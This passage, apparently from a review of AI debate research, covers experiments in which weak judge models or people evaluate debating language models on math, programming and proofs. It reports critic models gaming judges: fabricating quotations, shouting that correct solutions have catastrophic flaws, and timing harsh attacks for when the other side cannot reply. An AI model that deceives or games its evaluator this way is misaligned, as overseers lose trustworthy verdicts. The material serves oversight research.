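The limits didn't make Bob honest either. Kenton and colleagues report that he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. He also invented quotations when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words.

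Another 2026 experiment trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Alice's solutions improved more than in consultancy, but less than when she was rewarded for correct answers. In the version where Bob spoke twice, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. Bob had learned to agree with Alice in his first speech and then attack her solution harshly in his second, when she could no longer reply.

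Alice's accuracy kept rising anyway. This can happen because training compares several attempts at the same problem. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

The researchers ran each version once and put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, the curves for the different rewards were no longer clearly separate, because that judge was almost always right at the start. Kenton and colleagues also note that the debaters had largely mastered the problems before training, and suspect that this is why the team limited how much the debaters could write.

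### Does the critic have to learn?

In a zero-sum game, Bob is supposed to improve along with Alice. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether he needs to, without training any models. For each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, it generated 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. It then simulated a better Alice by choosing the solutions the judge scored highest, and a better Bob by choosing the criticisms that lowered those scores most.

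In programming and proofs, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding an ordinary criticism reduced this problem, and choosing better criticisms made almost no further difference. A reply from Alice helped in programming and puzzles but hurt in proofs, where giving her more room to think helped more than adding a debate.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where debates against a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Both results may be right, because choosing the best of a few dozen solutions optimizes Alice's answers much less than a long training run does, and Alice may need more time to find tricks that defeat an unchanging critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. Its estimates were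 also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better Bob.

Bob's ability to find mistakes may not be the main limit. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned well when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

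### The same game with another judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested one protocol with five pairs of debater and judge models. The consultant in the baseline chose its own answer, so it was never forced to lie. The researchers scored verdicts by averaging how well the judge recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised incorrect ones. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points with three of the pairs and made no significant difference with the other two.

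Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one pair where debate did not help, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancy but only 16–31% of those from debate, where it had started to summarise what the critic said. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a debate.

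In programming, the researchers also checked whether debate's benefit came simply from using more computation. Adding a second independent consultant still produced worse results than debate.

Experiments with human judges also show that the results depend on who is judging. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and had people and several AI models judge the debates. The rules and debaters stayed the same, so any differences in the results came from the judges. People benefited more from a debate if they had been unsure beforehand, and their verdicts were more reliable when they were very confident afterward.
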